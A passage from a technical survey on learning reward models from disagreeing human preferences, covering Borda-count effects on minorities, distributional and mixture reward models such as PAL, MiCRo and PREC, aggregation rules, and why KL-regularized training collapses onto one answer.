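Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training adjusts each score until the slope of the loss with respect to that score is zero, which happens when the option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An option's predicted win rate increases with its score, because a higher score raises its chances against every opponent. So an option with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

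The theorem assumes that the choice probabilities are known for all pairs, which would take unlimited data, and that every option's score is finite. An option that always won would need an infinite score, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores. Real reward models see few of the possible pairs and use the same parameters to score all answers, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. Developers often reduce several people's labels to a majority vote before training. The model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

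### What the average hides about minorities

The Borda count measures how often people prefer an option, mostly without regard to how much it matters to them. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people give one answer a utility of 0.5 and a second answer 1. The other 10% also give the first answer 0.5, but they find the second offensive and give it −10. The second answer's average utility is −0.1, well below the first's 0.5, but it wins 56% of the comparisons, so the pooled reward ranks it first.

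Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which badly hurts students who need the money for the sake of a slight convenience to the rest.

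More comparisons of the same kind cannot fix this. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the labels are the same whether the 40% care a little or a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. They also show that the two rankings normally agree if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently from one option to the next. The Pell Grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

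The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developers include. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two answers have utilities of 6 and 1 for one group and 3 and 9 for another group of equal size. The second answer narrowly wins. If the developers add a third answer with a utility of 2 for everyone, the first answer moves ahead, with a Borda count of 0.62 against 0.55. The new answer is nobody's favorite, but it changes the ranking because the first answer beats it more reliably than the second does.

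Near-copies can have a similar effect. A language model may produce ten paraphrases of one good answer and only one version of another. Halpern and colleagues explain that such duplicates can change the scores of unrelated answers. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers in crowded regions of the embedding space, but someone still has to choose the embedding and a distance measure.

To look for such effects in real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four replies ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely." The researchers divided people by political leaning, estimated each group's utilities and treated the replies as competing options. The third reply had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at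 all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, so it shows that the problem can occur with real opinions but not how often it does.

### Coarse and fine embeddings

A reward model has to give the same score to any two answers with the same embedding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study the effects of this constraint when people disagree.

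Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, and three equal groups of people. The first group ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z and two thirds prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. To match each two-thirds majority, the preferred answer's score would have to be higher by log 2, or 0.69. These differences would add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the differences between any three scores, taken around the cycle, must add up to zero.

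A coarse embedding that merges X and Z cannot represent the preference between them. A fine embedding separates all three answers but then exposes the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss, meaning the amount by which a reward falls short of a perfect prediction of the pooled choices, splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss measures the preferences lost when the embedding merges answers. The agreement cost measures how badly a single set of scores fits the remaining preferences. As an embedding gains dimensions, the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same.

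As the embeddings became finer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in experiments on simulated choices, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot answers. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of fineness, and Dong and colleagues conclude that finer embeddings can make a reward model worse.

However, with unlimited data and perfect training, a finer embedding can never raise the lowest achievable total loss, because the model can still give two answers the same score and so copy any reward that works with the coarser embedding. In the X-Y-Z example, the best fit gives all three answers equal scores with either embedding, so the total loss is the same, though some of it moves from one part to the other. The minimum at intermediate sizes probably comes from how the researchers fitted the rewards, and limited data could produce a similar pattern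 in practice.

A reward can also have a low total loss without suiting everyone. In the robot example, merging A and B with the embedding |x| adds no loss because the pooled preference between them is exactly 50–50, even though the two groups want different sides.

### Distributional preference learning

The proposal by Siththaranjan and colleagues to predict a spread of scores, called distributional preference learning, dates from 2023 and has two versions. The first predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and assumes a bell-shaped distribution. The probability that A beats B is then

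P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second version divides the range of scores into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each step, so it can represent several peaks.

They first tested the idea on options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 has utility a. From 0.8 upward, the utility is either 2a or 0 with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The average utility is a throughout, so options with higher numbers are better on average. An ordinary reward model instead followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.9 only level with option 0.4 because 0.9 loses to nearly everything half of the time. Distributional preference learning correctly predicted a wide spread of utilities for the options from 0.8 upward.

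The larger test used the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels mentioned in the introduction to this report. The researchers collected jailbreak prompts, which trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe answer with a harmful one for each. They counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer, and how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary prompts:

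| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed steps | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

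The cautious versions rank answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted score distribution. A helpful but harmful answer gets a wide distribution and therefore a low score. Ranking by the mean did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model, so all of the improvement came from using the 1st percentile.

The predicted spreads also showed that the data mixed two kinds of labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers account for. For the version that predicts a mean and standard deviation, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined.

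Caution makes sense for jailbreaks but can push a policy toward a compromise. Suppose the robot's using the gate has a utility of 0.5 for everyone, while passing on the left has a utility of 2 for half the people and 0 for the rest. Passing on the left is better on average. But if the model had learned these utilities correctly, a cautious rule would compare the lowest utility of each option, 0.5 and 0, and choose the gate.

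Anonymous comparisons may also contain too little information to find the spread. In the original collision example, ordinary scores match the pooled choices exactly. Distributions of many different widths would match them just as well, so one couldn't tell from the data that two groups disagree about A and B.

### Diffusion Reward Models

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) predict a distribution of scores without fixing its shape in advance. A small diffusion network, guided by a language model's embedding of the prompt and answer, turns random noise into a score in ten steps. The researchers repeat this 32 times, and the resulting scores may form one cluster or several. In most tests, they use the average score as the reward.

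They trained one version, DRM-Multi, on 569,000 examples with ratings of up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Another version, DRM-Pref, learned from 273,000 pairs of answers. Because the pairs had no ratings, the researchers assigned artificial target scores, with a fixed gap of 1 between the better answer and the worse one. The next table gives averages over five benchmarks, one of which counts as two tests:

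| Reward model | Output for each answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Single score | 62.3 |
| QRM, 8B | Set of quantiles | 64.1 |
| DRM-Pref, 8B | Samples from a diffusion network | 65.8 |
| URM, 8B | Mean and variance | 66.1 |
| DRM-Multi, 8B | Samples from a diffusion network | 66.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Single score | 76.9 |

The fairest comparison for DRM-Multi is ArmoRM, which used the same training data and underlying language model. DRM-Multi scored 3.9 points higher, but more than half of that gain came from one benchmark, RMB. Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives a single score, did far better than all the distributional models. Its training data differed, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that a reward model doesn't need to predict a distribution to do well on these tests.

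The researchers' picture of a score distribution with several peaks covers only one prompt and answer. A broader test used answers that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. DRM-Multi predicted separate clusters of scores for 63.2% of the answers that received both low and high ratings, and for 37.6% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. The predicted clusters are therefore related to real disagreement, but many appear where people nearly agreed.

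For helpfulness, DRM-Multi's predictions were closer to the human ratings than a single distribution used for every answer. The average distance was 0.80 for DRM-Multi and 1.03 for the single distribution, measured by how far probability would have to move along the rating scale to match the human ratings. For correctness, DRM-Multi was better by this measure but slightly worse by two others.

Knowing the distribution helped most when the model could skip uncertain cases. Skipping the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on RMB by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. When the model had to decide every case, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average score improved results by less than 0.4 points. A chatbot trained with DRM-Multi as its reward scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 71.5 for ArmoRM and 73.6 for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model.

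### Several opinions of one answer and several good answers

When people disagree about one answer, the distribution of its predicted scores can have several peaks, which is different from there being several good answers. If half of the people give a pass on the left a score of 2 and the other half give it 0, the distribution of scores for that one behavior has two peaks. If everyone gives both passes a 2 and the collision a −1, nobody disagrees, but the reward function has two peaks because two behaviors are good, as with r₂.

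Predicting a distribution alone does not correct a reward that peaks between good solutions. If the embedding places a collision near both good passes, a diffusion network may give the collision a high score in all 32 samples. When developers average the samples into one reward, the policy receives a single number for each behavior, just as it would from an ordinary reward model.

Separate distributions also don't show who holds which opinion, so a robot could not use them to choose which opinion to follow for a particular person. That requires separate reward functions, which methods such as PAL and MiCRo try to learn. MiCRo also includes a proof that a single Bradley-Terry model's error cannot fall below a certain level when groups differ.

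## Learning several reward functions from mixed preferences

A mixture reward model is a weighted set of reward functions, each accounting for part of the preference data. Unlike a distributional reward model, it can represent which preferences occur together in the same person.

### The likelihood of a mixture

Suppose that M reward functions R₁, …, R_M, the components, produced the data, and that component m produced a share α_m of the labels. For pairwise comparisons, the mixture predicts

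P(A preferred to B) = Σ α_m / (1 + exp(−(R_m(A) − R_m(B))))

where the sum runs over the components. This averages Bradley-Terry probabilities, which is different from averaging the rewards and then applying the Bradley-Terry model once.

Training adjusts the rewards and the shares together to maximize the probability of people's choices. A common procedure, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between estimating how likely each component is to have produced each label and refitting each component, giving more weight to the labels it probably produced.

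The estimate comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose 60% of people belong to group 1, which gets a utility of 2 from passing the obstacle on the left and 0 from passing on the right, and 40% belong to group 2, which has the reverse preference. People choose their own side 88% of the time. Someone who picks left over right then belongs to group 1 with probability

0.6 × 0.88 / (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12) = 0.92

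So we can learn a lot about a person from a single answer once we know the two reward functions, but learning those functions from mixed answers is harder.

### Rankings of six trajectories

Myers and colleagues introduced this approach for robots that learn rewards from rankings. For the robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves, each reward function is a weighted sum of 13 features. Three features indicate which shelf the robot uses, and the others describe things like speed, grip and whether anything fell. Because each shelf has its own weight, a single reward function could score the top and bottom shelves equally high. But it could not represent that one person wants the top shelf and another wants the bottom one.

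A person ranks six trajectories at a time. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, assumes that people pick their favorite with probability proportional to exp(R), then pick again from the remaining five, and so on. If ξ₁ is the trajectory in first place and ξ₆ the one in last place, the mixture gives the ranking the probability

Σ_m α_m × Π_i [exp(R_m(ξ_i)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(R_m(ξ_j))]

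The product runs over the places in the ranking and sits inside the sum over components, so a single component produces the whole ranking.

The researchers simulated 100 pairs of artificial experts, had each pair answer 15 ranking questions, and measured the squared error between the true and learned weights. When the model learned two reward functions, the error fell as it received more rankings. When it learned only one, the median error stayed about the same and the mean rose erratically. Part of this difference is built into the measure, which compares the single learned reward with both true ones. By the averaging identity, its total error is at least half the squared distance between the two true rewards. The simulation therefore gives stronger evidence that the method can recover two reward functions than it does that a single one predicts choices badly.

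Two studies with real people covered different sources of mixed preferences. In the LunarLander study, 24 people ranked flights of a simulated spacecraft. Each question came with an instruction to prefer either soft landings or staying in the air as long as possible, and the learner didn't see which. In the other study, 26 people in 13 pairs watched videos of a real Fetch robot placing the banana, and the learner didn't know which member of a pair had answered.

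An additional analysis compared one reward function with two on these human rankings. The score is the average log-probability of new rankings, so higher is better:

| Model | LunarLander | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| Two reward functions | −5.91 | −4.70 |
| All 720 orders equally likely | −6.58 | −6.58 |

The difference for the Fetch robot could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The difference for LunarLander is statistically clear, but the single reward was crude. Its weights were the summed features of the top-ranked trajectories, so it ignored the other five places in each ranking. It predicted the LunarLander rankings worse than uniform guessing. A properly fitted single reward might have come closer to the mixture.

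The user studies mainly compared two ways of choosing the six trajectories in each question. One picked them at random, and the other picked six whose ranking should reveal the most about the weights and shares. In LunarLander, nine or ten questions chosen the second way were as informative as 15 random ones. For the Fetch robot, the second method needed about 10% fewer questions. The researchers considered it unsafe to train the real robot by reinforcement learning, so they trained policies on the learned rewards only in simulation.

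### When unlimited data would reveal the components

A mixture is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its shares and reward functions, apart from the order of the components and a constant added to each reward. Some mixtures are not identifiable from pairwise comparisons.

Suppose the obstacle has a gate in the middle. Half of the people give the left side, the gate and the right side utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half have the opposite utilities. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, as if everyone were indifferent, so collecting more comparisons from anonymous people would not help. Rankings of all three options would reveal the groups. About 77% of the rankings would be left-gate-right or right-gate-left, while indifferent people would produce these two orders only 33% of the time.

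A ranking helps because it contains several choices by the same person. Linked comparisons by one person help for a similar reason. If each person compares the left side with the gate and then the gate with the right side, 79% will favor the same direction both times, choosing either the left side and then the gate, or the gate and then the right side. If people were indifferent, 50% would do so.

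For rankings, Myers and colleagues rely on a theorem published by Zhao, Piech and Xia in 2016. M components are generically identifiable from rankings of K items if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means factorial, so K = 6 gives 2! = 2 components and K = 8 gives 3! = 6. "Generically" means that there may be exceptions, but parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of hitting one.

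The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, confirmed with a different proof that rankings of four items are enough for two components. Myers and colleagues fitted five components to simulated rankings of six items, well beyond what their theorem guarantees, and their method still worked better than the alternatives.

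Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that two Bradley-Terry components are generically identifiable from pairwise comparisons alone if there are at least five items. Myers and colleagues' conclusion from the 2016 results, that comparison-based methods could not be extended to several reward functions, is therefore too strong. They based it on the fact that pairwise data cannot separate the modes in some cases, and the gate is one of those cases.

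Counting equations and unknowns makes the number five plausible. With n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities, each giving one equation. A mixture of two components has 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 rewards for each component, since one reward can be set to zero, and one share. Four items give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, while five items give 10 equations for 9 unknowns. Two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences remain an exception however many items there are.

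This result assumes exactly two components and exact knowledge of every choice probability. In practice, two groups that are nearly equal and opposite would be almost as hard to separate as the exceptional case. Without assuming a number of groups, Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimizes an average loss can reliably estimate how much people's reward differences vary unless it has information about annotators. The two results are compatible because the negative one needs only a few populations on which every such method fails, while generic identifiability excludes exceptional populations.

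Forced choices also make disagreement ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in the labels reflects lasting differences, ties that annotators had no way to record, or both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues arguing that binary labels can be insufficient when groups differ and that developers should collect richer feedback.

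Real reward models compute scores from features instead of learning a separate score for each item. This adds structure but also creates new ways for different parameters to fit equally well. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, prove that two components with known features are generically identifiable under a condition on those features. They also give an example in which even a single component is ambiguous. A carmaker observes how two customers with different incomes choose between two cars. Two sets of weights predict exactly the same choices between these cars, but one implies that richer customers are more attracted to high prices and the other implies that they are less attracted. The carmaker therefore could not safely use either set to price a new car.

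### PAL and shared ideal points

Later methods fit mixtures to comparisons by adding structure of this kind. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use labels grouped by person. They assume that everyone has an ideal point, meaning the point in embedding space that the person likes best, and prefers whatever is closer to it. To avoid learning each person's ideal point from scratch, PAL learns K prototypes p₁, …, p_K for the whole population and places person i at a weighted average of them:

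aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢ_K p_K

The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. In one version of PAL, a learned function f maps both answers and ideal points into a new space, and the reward is −‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖². Everyone's labels help train f and the prototypes, while each person's own labels determine that person's weights.

This worked very well when the researchers built disagreement into the data by adding color filters to pairs of generated images and simulating two groups who liked different filters. In the most strongly filtered version, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward function. But on real comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using several prototypes made almost no difference. Accuracy for people in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

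Chen, Rege and colleagues attribute such results to how developers collect preference data. Annotators often follow strict instructions, and researchers on the summary project kept only those who agreed with them closely enough. In a large image dataset, annotators agreed on 94% of the 12,487 pairs labeled by more than one person. Fitting a mixture of reward functions cannot recover preferences that annotators were told to set aside.

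PAL's assumption of one ideal point per person also brings back the problems of single-prototype rewards. In the solid obstacle example, suppose that f leaves x unchanged. PAL then predicts that a person whose ideal point is −1 prefers a collision at 0 to a safe pass at +1, because 0 is closer. No ideal point fits someone who is happy with either side. A more flexible f could fix this by moving the collision away from both sides.

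New users are another weak point. Before they have answered any questions, PAL can use the average of the learned ideal points for them. With prototypes at −1 and +1 and equal numbers of people at each, that average is 0, in the middle of the obstacle. The alternative is to ask a new user for a few comparisons and fit only that user's weights, leaving f and the prototypes fixed. In tests with simulated users, the number of answers needed grew with the number of prototypes.

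### MiCRo and routing by context

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relies on context rather than on knowing who gave each label. It adds several linear final layers, or heads, to an existing reward model of 3 billion parameters, which it leaves unchanged. Each head acts as one component. A small network, the router, takes the prompt as input and gives each head a weight. An extra term in the training loss discourages the router from giving all the weight to one head.

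In a second stage, they train the router on comparisons that come with a description of what the user wants, such as a technically accurate explanation. They use only 50 comparisons for each quality a user might want. For each comparison, they multiply each head's weight by exp(−loss/τ), so heads that predicted the choice well gain weight, and then train the router to reproduce the new weights.

Their argument for using several heads is a lower bound on the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model when K groups have different preferences:

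loss ≥ 2ρK × V + H

Here ρ is a lower limit on every group's share, and V is the variance across groups in the probability of preferring one answer to another. H is the loss that would remain even if the model were given each person's group, because people do not always choose consistently. In the comparison of left with right, two equal groups prefer the left 88% and 12% of the time, so V is 0.145 and, by the bound, the extra loss is at least 0.29. The actual extra loss is 0.33, since the best single prediction is 50%.

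The paper averages each group's probabilities over many pairs before computing V. If the two answers in each pair are independent samples in random order, every group's average is 50% and V is zero. The bound is therefore informative only when applied pair by pair, as in this example. The same proof works when the bound is applied this way.

The proof doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry form, so the bound applies to any prediction made without information about which group is choosing. A mixture without that information also predicts 50% for left against right and has exactly the same loss. The extra loss disappears only when the model is given information that identifies the group.

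The experiments largely agree with this. They used two datasets that rate answers on several qualities, HelpSteer2 (five qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity) and RPR (nine, including humor and scientific rigor). Shen and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons, so one pair of answers could have opposite labels for two qualities. They also removed training pairs on which all the qualities agreed. The table shows average accuracy over the qualities:

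| Test | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 3B model | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B model | 74.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| RPR, 3B model | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| RPR, 8B model | 62.2% | 60.6% | 84.4% |

A mixture with fixed weights clearly helped in only one of the four cases, RPR with the 3B model. MiCRo, which was given information about what the user wanted, always did better than the single reward, though the gains on HelpSteer2 were small.

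The large gains on RPR depend partly on the amount of conflict in the training data. The single 3B reward agreed with the humor labels 88% of the time but with the scientific-rigor labels only 33% of the time, so it had learned to score the less rigorous answer higher. After training on a general collection of about 700,000 comparisons instead, the single reward reached 80.0% on RPR and MiCRo 81.1%.

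### PREC and groups of robot users

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) learn one reward function and one policy for each group of users. They keep the number of groups small for practical reasons. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, so a separate policy for every customer would be hard to approve. Each customer also provides few labels, and some of these are mistakes.

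Their method, PREC, works as follows:

1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. This gives an embedding of the robot's behavior without using any human labels.
2. Users label short stretches of behavior as good or bad. Each group has a reward function that converts its average reward over a stretch into the probability of a "good" label.
3. The method assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains all of that user's labels.
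4. It retrains each group's reward function, mainly on the labels of its own members. Other users' labels get a small weight, which keeps a group with few members from fitting their mistakes.
5. It repeats the assignment and retraining steps, then trains one policy per group by reinforcement learning on recorded data.

Anonymous comparisons lack a link between labels, and step 3 provides it. The researchers tested PREC with 30 scripted users on four simulated walking and running robots. Each user had a different weighting of three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency.

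With 50 labels per user, PREC grouped similar users better than the alternatives, especially when there were more groups. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, it scored 0.64 with two groups and 0.54 with five. The best alternative scored 0.62 and 0.27, even though it had direct access to the three qualities that determined the users' preferences.

In most comparisons, the policies for three or five groups also satisfied users at least as well as a single shared policy or separate models for each user. This was true for both the average user and the least satisfied 30%, and largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. With so few labels, the benefit of sharing data within a group outweighed the loss of individual detail. PREC has not yet been tested with real users or on physical robots, and three weights may not fully capture people's preferences.

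### Several prototypes for a different purpose

A reward model can also have several prototypes without being a mixture reward model. *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Proto-RM, a reward model designed to train on fewer human labels. It keeps one set of prototypes for chosen answers and another for rejected ones. Like infinite mixture prototypes, it adds a new prototype when an answer is too far from the existing ones. It replaces an answer's embedding with an average of prototypes, weighted toward the closest ones, and a linear layer turns that average into one score.

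Trained on 20% of a dataset of summary comparisons, Proto-RM predicted 68.7% of human choices, and an ordinary reward model predicted 67.5%. Proto-RM came within 0.2 percentage points of the 68.9% that the ordinary model reached with all the data, but the ordinary model itself gained only 1.4 points from the other 80%. On a second dataset, of answers from a web-browsing model, Proto-RM scored 60.6% with 20% of the data and the ordinary model scored 58.4%.

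These prototypes do not represent different people or contexts, and an answer's score is the same for everyone. They also don't guarantee that an answer between two good solutions scores lower than either. Because the last layer is linear, an answer halfway between two equally good prototypes gets the same score as they do, unless some other prototype is close enough to change the average.

### Choosing the number of components

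All these methods except Proto-RM, which adds prototypes by a distance rule, need someone to choose the number of components. A larger mixture can always reproduce a smaller one by giving the extra components zero weight, so its best fit to the training data is never worse. Developers therefore have to compare mixtures on held-out data.

Choosing too few components seems to do more harm than choosing too many. In a simulation with five true reward functions, Myers and colleagues got their best predictions with five and seven components, and only the one-component model was significantly worse. Shen and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower with too few heads and leveled off as more were added. But with more heads, the router needed more labeled examples to learn which one to use, so they suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

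Their results on HelpSteer2 show why this could help. Three of the five heads scored 81% to 83% at predicting helpfulness and 83% to 85% at predicting verbosity. The other two scored 64% to 66% on helpfulness and 92% to 93% on verbosity. The five heads thus seem to represent roughly two kinds of preference. They correspond to qualities of an answer, so reading them as five types of people would be a mistake.

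There may be no correct number of reward functions. Preferences for driving speed, for example, probably vary continuously, so any division into groups is a matter of convenience. PREC therefore lets the company deploying the robots choose the number, based on how many policies it has the resources to validate.

### Turning several rewards into one action

A policy has to act, and the components may recommend different actions. The simplest response is to average their rewards. If every component is a weighted sum of the same features Φ, as in Myers and colleagues' method, then

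Σ α_m (w_m·Φ) = (Σ α_m w_m)·Φ

Averaging the linear rewards produces a single linear reward with averaged weights. If two people want the banana on different shelves, the robot still has only one set of shelf scores and cannot serve both. Averaging can still improve on a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled choices, because it ranks options by average utility instead of by how often people choose them over other options.

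This requires utilities that can be compared across people, which choices alone do not provide. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses more consistently between two options when the difference in their rewards is larger. A person who answers carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares little about which option they get.

The following example compares several ways of acting. As before, 60% of people get a utility of 2 from the left and 0 from the right, and the other 40% have the reverse preference. The gate in the middle gives everyone 0.5. The last two columns show the average utility for each group:

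| Rule | What the robot does | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the rewards | Always goes left | 2 | 0 |
| Take the highest component for each option | Goes left or right, which tie | 2 or 0 | 0 or 2 |
| Sample a component by its share | Goes left 60% of the time | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Maximize the lower reward of each option | Uses the gate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximize the worst-off group's expected reward | Goes left half the time | 1 | 1 |
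| Find out the person's group | Goes to that person's side | 2 | 2 |

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, aims to protect the worst-off group. Shen and colleagues describe it as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models that sorts the data into distinct groups and optimizes for minority preferences. In the table, the robot's choice depends on what "worst-off" refers to. If the robot judges each option separately, it chooses the gate, which is neither group's favorite. If it judges the whole policy by expected reward, it can alternate between the sides, which is better for both groups. If the gate's utility were 1.5, both versions would choose it.

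Rules that compare reward levels across groups also depend on where each group's zero point is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to group 1's reward changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes group 2 the worst-off whatever the robot does, so maximizing the worst-off group's reward would always send the robot right. Taking the highest component would always send it left. Developers therefore have to fix a common zero point first, for example by setting each group's average reward under the reference model to zero. Averaging and sampling do not have this problem, since adding a constant to a component does not change which option scores highest under it.

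The right rule depends on why there are several modes. If the components describe different solutions that the same person accepts, taking the highest reward makes sense. For −(x + 1)² and −(x − 1)², this gives the nearest-example reward, −(|x| − 1)², which peaks on both sides of the obstacle. Sampling a component is equally safe here and adds variety. But if one component has learned something harmful and we take the highest reward, behavior can score well because of that component alone, even if all the others give it a low reward. Shen and colleagues warn that their heads could learn malicious preferences. They suggest testing each head on safety data and switching off any that fail.

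When different people want different things, the best solution is to identify each person's preference and follow it. PREC does this by assigning users to groups, and PAL by fitting weights for each user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes methods that use EM to jointly learn user types and a policy for each type, without a separate reward model. When one action has to serve everyone, such as choosing the route of a shared bus, someone has to decide openly whether to prioritize the average outcome or the outcome for the worst-off group.

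If the right answer depends on missing information, averaging and sampling are poor substitutes for it. Routing by context works better, provided the context contains the answer. Otherwise the robot should ask, if a mistake would lose more utility than asking would. In the 60–40 example, always going left gives an average utility of 1.2 and knowing which side the person prefers gives 2, so a question that reveals the preference is worth asking if asking it loses less than 0.8. The robot needs to ask about a stable preference only once, but if the right side depends on where a door is, it may have to ask again whenever the door could have moved.

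## Why reward maximization settles on one answer even when several score well

Suppose a reward model has none of the flaws described so far and gives every good answer a high score and every bad answer a low one. A policy trained on it may still give only one of the good answers, partly because of the training objective.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let β be the weight of the KL penalty, R(y) the reward of answer y, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The usual objective for language models is then

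Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the best policy by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals

β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself. For two answers A and B, Z cancels:

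π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

If two good answers, A and B, have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal probabilities under the reference model, then with β = 0.05 the odds of A over B are exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4 to 1. If both instead have a reward of 1.0 but the reference model gives A nine times as often as B, the exponential is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β.

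The table extends both cases to other values of β. The last column assumes that, in the case with equal rewards, half of the reference model's answers are bad and have a reward of 0:

| β | Rewards 1.0 and 0.9, reference odds 1 to 1 | Equal rewards, reference odds 9 to 1 | Bad answers, equal-reward case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | Almost none |
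| 0.001 | About 10⁴³ to 1 | 9 to 1 | Almost none |

At β = 0.2, nearly all the bad answers are gone, and a small gap in reward between good answers has only a small effect on how often the model gives each one. Lowering β further removes few bad answers but makes that gap largely determine which answer the model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. Reward models can score equally good answers differently, so a gap of 0.1 may not reflect any difference in quality.

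A rare answer can overtake a common one if it scores high enough. The two are equally likely when the rare answer's extra reward equals β times the logarithm of the reference odds. For odds of 9 to 1 and β = 0.05, that is 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another, about one-seventh as likely, had a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

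### Whether the objective itself calls for collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a collapsed policy is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set, so a better optimizer would not help. This is convincing when rewards differ and β is small. But when rewards are equal, π* keeps the good answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so any imbalance between them comes from that model. In the 9-to-1 example, the rare answer's probability rises from 5% to 10% as the bad answers disappear.

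One of their experiments produced more collapse than this formula can easily explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model writing only one number. In most of those runs the number was 1, which was already more likely under the original model. According to the formula, equal rewards should leave the original odds unchanged, so it can explain the runs that settled on 1 only if the original model almost never wrote 2, and it cannot explain any run that settled on 2.

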